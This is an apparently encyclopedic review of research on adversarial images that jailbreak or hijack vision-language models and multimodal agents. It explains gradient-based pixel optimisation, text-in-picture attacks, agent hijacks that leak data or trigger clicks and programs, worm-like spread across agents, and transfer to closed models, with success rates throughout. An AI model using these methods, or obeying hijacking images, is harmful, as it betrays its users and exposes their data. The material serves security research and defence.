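# Image hijacks and adversarial-image jailbreaks of vision-language models

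## How a vision-language model reads a picture, and how a picture can be turned against it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and read screens for software agents. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, but since 2023 researchers have shown that a picture can bypass that training. An attacker adjusts the pixels, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse or does things its user never asked for. A picture optimised in this way is called an adversarial image.

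### From pixels to words

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words, and the language model writes the answer.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that the usual kind of encoder cuts a picture into small patches. For example, a colour photograph 224 pixels square can be cut into 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side and made up of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). The encoder projects each patch to a vector, and a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, refines each vector using information from the others. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions.

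The connector can be very simple. LLaVA, an open model used in much of the attack research, was introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) with a single trainable matrix as its connector, which gives CLIP's vectors the same length as the language model's word vectors. The patch vectors then enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token (a word or a piece of one), as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The language model writes one token at a time, computing the probabilities for each from the picture and all the text so far.

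Newer models keep this basic design and add to it. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual vectors into one, so 196 would become 49 (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). The model also feeds vectors from inside the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. All of these steps are smooth arithmetic, so a tiny change in a pixel produces a tiny change in the probability of the next word, which an attacker can compute.

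Some early-fusion models block the gradient between the output and the pixels. Meta's Chameleon has an image tokeniser that encodes a 512 × 512 picture as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 (*MoMa*, 2024), and one transformer processes these together with the text tokens. The tokeniser rounds each image vector to an entry in the codebook, so most tiny pixel changes alter no tokens and a few flip a token outright, which leaves no useful gradient. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got round this by training a small network as a smooth approximation of the rounding step.

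Papers use "early fusion" to mean different things. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, apply it to models that take in raw image patches with no separate encoder and no rounding, so the gradient can pass back to the pixels. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use it for mixing pictures into the training data from the start, and their own models keep a ready-made encoder. Qwen3.5 learned from text, images and video together and still has a vision encoder, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). An attacker therefore can't tell from the label "natively multimodal" whether a model has a rounding step that blocks the gradient.

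### Optimising the pixels

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with the answers they want, including refusals. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that get high scores from a second model trained on human preferences.

An attacker who wants to undo this picks a target text, such as the opening words of a compliant answer, and defines a loss that falls as the model gives that text a higher probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The attacker then computes the gradient, as developers do in training, to find how a small change to any number in the system would change the loss. Developers use the gradient to adjust the weights while the training pictures stay fixed, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture's pixel values.

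The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the benchmark for image classifiers. That paper argued that attacks based on gradients are in a sense universal, since nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients too. One step of PGD, for an attacker who wants to lower the loss *L*, is

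*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ − α · sign(∇*L*) )

where *x*ₜ is the picture after *t* steps, ∇*L* the gradient with respect to its pixels, α a small step size, and Π the operation that clips every pixel back into the permitted range. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule with a plus sign, because its attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct answer.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far each pixel value may move from its original. If a value starts at 0.500 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) and ε is 16/255, or about 0.063, it must stay between about 0.437 and 0.563. If each step moves it by 1/255 and the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the value reaches the edge of that range after sixteen steps, and clipping cancels the seventeenth. Changing one value by this much has almost no effect, but a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values,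 and the procedure moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Who attacks whom, and to what end

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and gradients, as does anyone who downloads an open model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read answers, but may optimise an image on an accessible model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the target. An image transfers if it succeeds against a model that was not used in the optimisation. An image is universal if it works with many different text requests on the same model, even if it fails on every other model. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, Rando and colleagues use "transfer attack" for an image that works on unseen requests.

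Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish a malicious user, who attacks the model to get forbidden output, from a malicious third party, who plants an input where an honest user's system will process it. A malicious user doesn't need stealth, so the picture can look like static. A third party usually needs the picture to look innocent, which gives a small ε a practical purpose. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, imagine an assistant that browses the web and can send email, and a picture on a website that makes it email the user's private data to the attacker. The attacker may also control only one patch of what the assistant sees, such as an image within a screenshot.

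Attacks differ in their aim as well:

- A jailbreak makes a model comply with a harmful request that its training taught it to refuse. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, did this with a single optimised picture.
- An image hijack makes a model show a behaviour of the attacker's choosing, whatever the user types. Bailey and colleagues count jailbreak images as one type of hijack, so the two categories overlap.
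- A perception attack changes what the model reports seeing (a dog becomes a cat, say) and gives it no instructions.
- A text-in-picture attack involves no optimisation of pixels at all. The attacker writes or draws the request legibly in the image, and the model reads it.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a text-in-picture attack, in which the forbidden words appear only in the picture. The attacker rewords a forbidden question as the heading of a list, draws the heading with three empty numbered items beneath it, and sends the picture with a neutral typed request to fill in the items. On 500 harmful questions and six open models, the attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, against 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions instead. Human reviewers judged the answers, and a question counted as a success if any of five tries worked. On a subset of 50 questions,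 a single try was enough for 82% on LLaVA and up to 60% on two other models.

The increases behind these averages varied widely between models. One version of the open model MiniGPT-4, built on the carefully trained Llama 2, went from 23.8% to 82.6%. Another, built on the weaker Vicuna, went only from 83.4% to 85.2% because it had hardly refused anything to begin with. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting point reflects confusion more than caution, because it often replied to typed questions that the image contained no such information.

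FigStep's success depends on both the picture and the fill-in-the-list trick. When Gong and colleagues typed the whole prompt, including the list, the success rate was 60% on LLaVA and 30% on the Llama-based MiniGPT-4, compared with 92% and 90% for the drawn version. Drawing the plain question and asking the model to answer it gave 0% and 26%. They think the picture helps because refusal training had covered typed text but not the visual route into the same model. In support, they found that LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 represent harmless and forbidden questions quite differently when the questions are typed, but the representations overlap when the questions are FigStep pictures. Commercial models of the time were more resistant but still vulnerable, with success rates of 34% on GPT-4V and 48% on GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% for typed questions.

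### Why continuous input is harder to secure

More refusal training on pictures of text might close the gap that FigStep exploits. Optimised images pose a different problem, caused by the form of the input.

Pixel values are practically continuous, so an attacker can use the gradient to improve the whole picture a little at each step. Text tokens are discrete, and the gradient can at best help identify which substitutions are worth trying. GCG, the best-known text attack of this kind (Zou and colleagues, 2023), has to run the model on hundreds of candidate texts at each step. Rando and colleagues estimated that a successful jailbreak image for Chameleon took about a third of the computation of a GCG text, even though the image filled 1,024 tokens and the text only 20. Qi and colleagues found that an older text attack was weaker than their image attack despite using roughly twelve times the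 computation.

Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible image and text inputs. A 224 × 224 picture occupies 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4 and can take about 10^362507 different values, whereas 32 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10^128 combinations. These counts alone don't show how easy a model is to attack, because a model that ignored its image input entirely would accept just as many pictures, and none of them would jailbreak it. An attack depends on whether harmful inputs exist and whether a search can find them, and 10^128 texts is already far more than anyone could try one by one. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees the advantage of images and that better text searches might narrow it.

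Carlini and colleagues tested both text and image attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen toxic phrase, which is a crude test but easy to check. For text, they used two existing search algorithms, ARCA and GBDA, to insert 30 tokens into the user's message. When the tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative fine-tuned to avoid harmful output, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

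The result on Vicuna is weak evidence that its training made it robust, because the attacks often fail even when a successful input exists. They were tested on GPT-2 with puzzles for which brute-force search had already found an input that produced the required output. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Allowing ten times as many tokens raised these figures only to 30.6% and 9.5%.

Carlini and colleagues then used PGD on images, with essentially no limit on ε, to attack LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, and succeeded in 100% of cases on every model. The changes to the images were still small, averaging 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. (They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but by these figures the gap is three to four and a half times.) Making a model produce a toxic phrase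 is easier than getting it to carry out a harmful request, and the models were small ones from 2023. Even so, the contrast with the 8% success rate of text attacks on Vicuna is hard to dismiss, because MiniGPT-4 contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues conjecture from that overlap that an improved text attack may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned model. The images show that some input vectors make Vicuna misbehave, and the puzzles show that the text searches of the day were poor. The argument has a gap, because the vectors that a picture produces need not match those of any actual words, so the researchers present it as a conjecture.

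Later results mostly support this. In the experiments of Rando and colleagues, the text attack GCG jailbroke Chameleon on 64% of test requests, against 71% for images. GCG is not reliable on every model, though. Gong and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 0% to 10% of questions on the Llama-based MiniGPT-4, which had never answered those questions when they were typed plainly. The 71% for images holds only with the smooth imitation of the tokeniser. With Chameleon's real tokeniser switched back on, the best images fell to 47.5%, below the text attack. This would be expected if images owe their advantage to a usable gradient, which Chameleon's rounding step removes.

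## Images that jailbreak or control a model whose weights the attacker has

Carlini and colleagues only tried to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase. Qi and colleagues came closer to a general jailbreak, although they optimised their image without using any requests.

### A jailbreak from 66 sentences

Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They then searched for the image that makes the model most likely to write those sentences:

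minimise over *x*:  Σᵢ −log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th sentence and *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model writes it after seeing the image *x*. The search covered either all possible images or only those within ε of a picture of a panda.

The idea comes from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a language model to a new task by optimising its input without changing its weights. A few examples of the task are often enough. Qi and colleagues treat the image as a tuned prompt and the 66 sentences as examples of a harmful "mode" of the model. If they are right, the image should also make the model comply with requests unrelated to the sentences.

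They tested the attack on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampling ten answers to each and judging the answers by hand. With an unlimited perturbation budget, the image raised the success rate for identity attacks, a category close to the subject of the 66 sentences, from 26.2% to 78.5%. The jailbreak also generalised to categories the sentences did not cover, raising the rate for disinformation from 48.9% to 91.1% and for violence and crime from 50.1% to 84.0%.

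MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and violence when given the ordinary panda image, though, so the attack had only a weak safeguard to remove. Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more thorough safety training. On 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, the attack raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%, a larger increase than on MiniGPT-4 (34.8% to 67.2%). However, this test measures toxic wording, not compliance with harmful requests.

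A larger budget didn't always help the attack. At 16/255, disinformation rose by only ten points, to 58.9%, while violence reached 80.0%, close to its unlimited figure. The fourth category, hostility to humanity, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% at 16/255 and 73.3% at 32/255, then fell to 53.3% at 64/255. The reported percentages imply that this category had only three instructions, so these swings probably mean little.

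To compare the image attack with text, Qi and colleagues optimised 32 text tokens on the same 66 sentences. The text raised compliance with requests for identity attacks to 58.5% and for disinformation to 68.9%, but lowered compliance with violent requests to 24.0%, less than half the rate with no attack. The text search also never made the 66 sentences as likely as the image did, even with the image perturbation limited to ε = 16/255.

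### Choosing what the model does

An image from Qi and colleagues makes a model more harmful in general, but the user still has to ask for something harmful. An attacker who plants an image on a website wants a particular behaviour, whatever the user asks. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) hid instructions in images and sounds in attacks on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) points out that they gave only a few examples. The hidden instruction was also visible in the model's first answer.

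Bailey and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, which they call Behaviour Matching:

minimise over *x*:  Σ ℒ( *M*(*x*, *c*, *B*(*c*)), *B*(*c*) ), summed over all *c* in *C*

Here *c* is a text that a user might type, *C* is a large collection of such texts, and *B*(*c*) is the output the attacker wants in reply to *c*. The term *M*(*x*, *c*, *B*(*c*)) stands for the probabilities the model computes for each token of that output, given the image *x*, the text *c* and the earlier tokens. The loss ℒ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens of *B*(*c*).

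Summing over many user texts makes the image work with texts outside the collection. Because *B* can depend on *c*, the attacker can target more than a fixed sentence. In one attack, the model has to copy whatever the user typed into a command that emails it to the attacker.

Behaviour Matching needs examples of the desired output, and for some behaviours these are hard to write. Suppose an attacker wants the model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Writing thousands of consistent answers would be laborious, but typing an instruction to that effect is easy. In Prompt Matching, Bailey and colleagues run the model with the typed instruction *p* and an ordinary picture *I*, and use the result as the target:

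*B*(*c*) = *M*(*I*, *p* + *c*)

They then optimise an image that produces the same output without the instruction.

The target here is the model's full set of output probabilities, not just the text it writes. A model names the same capital of the United States whether or not someone has told it that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so matching only the text of that answer wouldn't help train the image to convey the claim about the tower. The instruction can still shift the probabilities of words the model didn't choose, so even the output for an unrelated question may contain some information about it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tried the more direct approach of giving an image the same vectors as a typed instruction, but they couldn't get the vectors close enough to affect the model much.

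### Four attacks and two claims

Bailey and colleagues tested four attacks on a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. In the fixed-string attack, the model had to output one specific sentence, word for word, that sent the user to a malicious website. The context-leak attack succeeded only if the model output a valid email command containing the user's text. For the jailbreak, they judged by hand whether the model made a reasonable effort to carry out each of 100 harmful requests. To test the attack meant to give the model a false belief, they used 20 questions whose answers depend on where the Eiffel Tower is.

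| Perturbation budget | Fixed string | Context leak | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Unmodified image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Text attack (GCG) | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not tested |

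The first three attacks fail almost completely when changes to each pixel are limited to 2/255, but mostly succeed at 4/255. The jailbreak works less well when there is no limit. Bailey and colleagues think this is because the optimisation overfits to its target, an opening line that agrees to the request. Late in the optimisation, the model would write that line and stop.

Bailey and colleagues state in their abstract that all four attacks succeed over 80% of the time and require "only small image perturbations". Both claims hold for the first three attacks at 16/255, but the false-belief attack reached 85% only when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. At 16/255 it succeeded on 10% of the questions, or two out of 20. When it did work, the model did more than repeat the false sentence. Asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber.

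Typing the instruction produced the false answer every time, and Bailey and colleagues treat that success rate as the upper limit for an image that imitates a typed prompt. Other kinds of image may not have this limit. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, MiniGPT-4 refused a typed instruction to talk like a certain character but followed an image optimised to have the same effect.

Bailey and colleagues also claim that images beat the best text attack at budgets of 8/255 and above. For jailbreaks the margin is small, with GCG at 82% and images at 90% to 92%, and GCG did better than images limited to 4/255 and images with no limit. The gap is far wider in the fixed-string and leak tests, but part of it comes from the scoring. In the fixed-string test, most of GCG's outputs contained the attacker's sentence followed by a few stray tokens. The exact-match rule counted these as failures,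 though a user might still have followed the link. Images win more clearly in the leak test, because GCG often produced pieces of the email command but didn't fill it in correctly.

Attacks are harder when the attacker controls only part of the picture. With a 60 × 60 pixel patch in a fixed place, about 7% of the picture, the fixed-string attack had a 95% success rate but the leak attack only 4%. The leak attack reached 92% with a patch of 100 × 100 pixels. When the patch could appear anywhere, the fixed-string attack needed a patch covering about half the picture, and the leak attack reached only 36% even with a patch covering about four fifths. Unlike the fixed patches, the moving ones contained readable words from the target sentence, such as "download", perhaps because the optimisation could no longer rely on quirks of the model tied to one position.

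### Agents that act on what they see

The email-sending assistant in Bailey and colleagues' study was hypothetical, but later studies attacked agents that click, type and run programs. In these systems, the attacker usually controls one image on a busy page, can't predict what will surround it, and needs the model's text output to be a valid action.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change each pixel value in one image by up to 16/256. The image takes up less than 5% of the page. Typical goals are to make the agent add the attacker's product to the basket or report a false price.

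The agents ran on GPT-4V and GPT-4o, whose weights the attacker didn't have. But many agents also use a small open model to caption the images on a page, and Wu and colleagues attacked that model. With GPT-4o, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message and 31% of the attacks achieved their goal. With GPT-4V, 67% of the attacks achieved their goal. Planting the message as plain text in the listing worked 40% of the time on GPT-4o. Without an open captioner, images optimised on CLIP models worked 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% of the time when there were no captions. Each task started on the page that contained the image, so all these figures assume that the agent sees it.

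Extra checks within the agent could make the attack less or more successful. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator, a model that reviews the agent's attempt and can send it back with comments. This lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when the evaluator saw a clean caption, but raised it to 36% when the evaluator saw the poisoned one. With the poisoned caption, the evaluator sometimes rejected good attempts and wrote comments that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal. For an agent that scores several possible actions before choosing one, the rates were similar, at 26% with the clean caption and 38% with the poisoned one. Five percentage points is only ten of the 200 tasks, so the direction of these effects is more convincing than their size.

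In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked the main model directly. The agents they attacked ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model, and used screenshots to operate a Windows computer. The attacker controls a patch covering about one seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or as the picture in a social media post. The patch has to make the model write a complete short program, which the agent then runs. One program exhausts the computer's memory and the other opens a pornographic website.

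The agent's software complicates the attack by drawing numbered boxes around the items on the screen and shrinking the screenshot before the model sees it. Aichberger and colleagues therefore placed the patch where there were no boxes and approximated the shrinking with a differentiable function.

A patch optimised for one user request and one screen worked every time there. It often worked with new requests too, but never on a new screen. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised patches on 12 requests and 12 screens together, which took roughly ten to thirty times as many steps. On new requests and new screens, these patches succeeded 100% of the time when the model always output its most probable token, and 75% to 90% of the time with ordinary random sampling.

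The patches were less reliable when other conditions changed. When different software drew the boxes, success without random sampling ranged from 40% to 98%. When the agent had first opened a browser and navigated to the site itself, success on new screens was 67% for one program and 42% for the other. One patch optimised jointly on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three but failed on a fourth that wasn't used in the optimisation. The tests also assumed that the attacker's post came first in the feed and that no icon covered the patch on the desktop.

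### Results from 2026

More recent work focuses more on the outcome of the agent's actions. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests patches on web pages against agents that use a computer, and counts an attack as successful only if the machine ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a configuration file changed or a service stopped.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, count an attack as successful when the browser clicks on the attacker's item. Their attacker has the agent's code and weights but controls only one image on the page, such as a product photo. On 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test site, the attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average at a perturbation limit of 16/255, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. Han and colleagues swapped the images in locally as the agent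 browsed the real sites, rather than uploading them.

Most of the improvement comes from modelling the software around the VLM. An agent labels the items on a page and the model answers with a label, such as "click 3". If the page loads in a different order, the attacker's product may become item 5, and an image optimised to produce "click 3" will make the agent click someone else's product. Han and colleagues rearranged the page throughout optimisation and updated the target label each time. They also analysed the agent's code to find which words of the answer reach the browser, and optimised the image for only those words. This step alone raised the average from 70.4% to 91.9%.

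The 91.9% success rate is for page layouts used in the optimisation. On new layouts, success fell by less than five points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by five to eight points for home services, where the pictures are smaller. The perturbation budget had a larger effect. On shopping tasks, the attack succeeded 73.2% of the time with a budget of 8/255, 93.8% with 16/255 and 98.9% with 32/255. After picking the attacker's item, one type of agent usually completed the purchase or booking, and it did both in 86.9% of all its runs.

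Han and colleagues also tested the method of Wu and colleagues, which succeeded only 8.9% to 15.6% of the time. The earlier rates of 31% and 67% came from agents running on different models and an attacker with a different goal, so the results don't contradict each other. Han and colleagues' main result also depends on the models used, which were open, had 4 to 34 billion parameters and were much weaker than those that now power commercial agents. Images optimised on one model family rarely worked on another.

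### One image, many agents

Aichberger and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could repost the image that hijacked it, so that the attack would spread like a computer worm. They leave this to future work, but *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had already simulated something similar. Its agents run on LLaVA-1.5 and chat in random pairs. In each chat, one agent picks a picture from its album and sends it to the other with a question about it. The other agent answers and stores the picture. The adversarial image has to make the first agent pick it and ask a harmful question, and make the second give a harmful answer.

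Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation from the study of epidemics. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, then

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

where β is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it questions a clean agent, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, as new pictures push old ones out of its album. The first term has a factor of one half because there is only one chat for every two agents. While *c* is small, the share grows at a rate of β/2 − γ, so the image spreads only if β > 2γ. It then settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β. If β were 0.8 and γ were 0.1, for example, three quarters of the agents would end up carrying it. A defence that pushes β down to 2γ or below would make the image die out.

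With 256 agents, one initial carrier and a budget of 8/255, 89.3% of the agents had produced the harmful text at least once by round 16, and 99.5% by round 24. Smaller albums slowed the spread, as the equation predicts. Instructions written legibly in a picture infected no agents. Some runs with smaller budgets also failed. In the failed runs that Gu and colleagues examined, the image kept spreading but the carriers no longer produced the exact text. The simulation favours the attacker, since every chat includes a picture and all the agents run on a model that the attacker has optimised against.

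The best-known result is a simulation of a million agents, nearly all of which produced the harmful text within 32 rounds. Gu and colleagues present it as the result of infecting one agent, but they put the image in the albums of 1,024 agents to save computation. By their equation, starting from one agent would take only about 14 more rounds if every carrier passed the image on and none lost it. But the equation doesn't account for chance, and a lone carrier might lose the image before passing it to anyone.

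## Do the images work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to optimise an image on a surrogate model and see whether it transfers. Early results were mixed. When Qi and colleagues tried their jailbreak images on models they hadn't optimised against, the output became more toxic. On LLaVA, the share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to at most 20.6%, compared with 52.3% for an image optimised on LLaVA itself. Bailey and colleagues tried to produce a specific behaviour rather than general toxicity, and found no transfer. A hijack they optimised on two models together succeeded 0% of the time on a third.

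### A search across 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models that combine different vision encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could check whether a shared component helps an image transfer. They optimised each image to make every attacked model as likely as possible to give compliant answers to a set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful the answers were and how much they would help the person asking.

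The attack worked on every model that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised against. It took fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The same images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the one attacked.

With image classifiers, attacking several models at once tends to improve transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore optimised one image against each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Optimising an image against eight models took about as many steps as optimising one against a single model.

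In these experiments, the images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four VLMs started from the same weights, and three were trained on extra data. An image optimised on the one without extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimised on. Images also transferred to later checkpoints of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40%, against 30% with no attack.

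Images made by attacking eight highly similar models together worked almost as well on a ninth. The exception was a VLM whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model. No image transferred to it, although it had started from the same weights as the others. Few attackers will have eight near copies of a commercial model, but they would have at least one if the company had lightly fine-tuned a public model.

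Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't ruled out transferable images. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they suggest that the optimisation may have had too much freedom. There are so many more possible images than short texts that the search may always find one that works only on the models it was run on.

Rando and colleagues saw the same pattern with Chameleon, an early-fusion model. A universal image optimised on the 7-billion-parameter version jailbroke that version on 72.5% of requests, but its success rate was 0% on the 30-billion-parameter version and 10% on LLaVA-1.6, compared with 8.8% on LLaVA-1.6 with no attack. Text attacks optimised with GCG on the 7-billion-parameter version transferred better, with success rates of up to 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6.

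### Same function, different representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest why text attacks transfer better than image attacks. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation of that input, and show with a simple example that only the first kind has to transfer.

Suppose a network turns an input *x* into a vector φ(*x*) of *H* numbers and computes its output with a fixed vector *w*:

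*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

A second network uses a rotated version of the same representation. If *Q* is the rotation matrix, this network represents *x* as *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and computes its output with *Q*ᵀ*w*. The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input that fools one fools the other equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by *w* · δ and the second's by (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · δ, which equals *w* · (*Q*δ). If the length of δ is limited, the attacker does the most damage to the first network by pointing δ in the direction of *w*. Dividing the damage to the second network by the damage to the first then gives

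transfer ratio = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. The last step holds because a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector.

If the rotation is random, *Qw* points in a random direction, and cos θ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the *H* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*H*. For large *H* the coordinate is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√*H*, and the average size of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

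average |cos θ| ≈ √(2/(π*H*))

For *H* = 4,096, this is about 1.2%. Half the time the ratio is negative, which means the attack pushes the second network away from the attacker's goal. A bound from Gupta and colleagues implies that the chance of a ratio of 10% or more in either direction is less than three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a VLM like δ, because it reaches the language model as vectors that don't correspond to words. The example doesn't establish this, because pixels are also an input, and by the same mathematics a change to them should transfer perfectly between two VLMs that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues also confirmed that pixel attacks transfer between image classifiers. Their explanation therefore also requires that the connectors of different VLMs turn the same adversarial picture into very different vectors.

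They have some evidence for this. No two of the VLMs they compared had similar representations of ordinary pictures just after the connector. When they bypassed the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attack transferred. Nobody can feed such vectors to a commercial model, but the result suggests that the connector is the obstacle. Schaeffer and colleagues' images also failed on the VLM whose connector had been through a separate stage of training, which supports the same explanation.

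Tests on language models without vision had similar results. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors placed in front of the typed text. These vectors mostly failed on independently developed models but transferred among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, whose representations were nearly parallel (cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models).

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, that their attacks on language models gave unstable results, and that they didn't test early-fusion models. They also cite research suggesting that representations grow more alike as models get larger. If so, images might transfer better between future models than between the small ones in these experiments.

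### Jailbreak images that transfer better

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove some of the freedom that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed. Their attack, UltraBreak, randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image during optimisation and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It also favours images that lead the surrogate to give answers close in meaning to the target text, without requiring the exact words.

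A single image optimised on Qwen2-VL succeeded 71% of the time on average against five other open models on the SafeBench benchmark. But those models complied with 41% of the same requests without any attack. One of them, LLaVA-1.6, complied with 80% without the attack, so its 88% under attack is weak evidence that the image transfers.

UltraBreak also adds wording to the typed request, and this has an effect of its own. The results on AdvBench, a set of requests that the models rarely answered unprompted, show how much the image contributes:

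| Target model | No attack | Typed part of the attack only | Typed part and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the typed wording accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models the image makes a large difference, which is transfer of a kind that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't find. The restrictions on the image seem to explain this transfer. Without them, the average success rate over the four models fell from 57.6% to 29.9%, not far above the 25.5% for the typed wording alone.

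The results on commercial models are weaker. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models, on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. The average success rate was 32% with the attack and 20% without it. The reported percentages imply about 50 requests for each model, so the gain is around six requests per model. The typed part of the attack may account for some of the gain, but Cui and colleagues report no test of it alone on these models.

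Optimising UltraBreak's images under random shifts and rotations produced shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues think these shapes work across models because VLMs generally learn to read text in pictures. If so, UltraBreak relies on the same ability as FigStep, which did almost as well on SafeBench (67% on the same five models) but needs a new picture for every request.

### Changing what the model sees

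Perception attacks transfer much better than jailbreaks. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein showed that an attacker with access to an open model's weights could change its captions with perturbations too small to notice. The same year, Dong and colleagues attacked Google's Bard, a closed chatbot, with images optimised on several surrogate models. Later attacks mostly refined this approach, using freely available encoders such as CLIP as surrogates.

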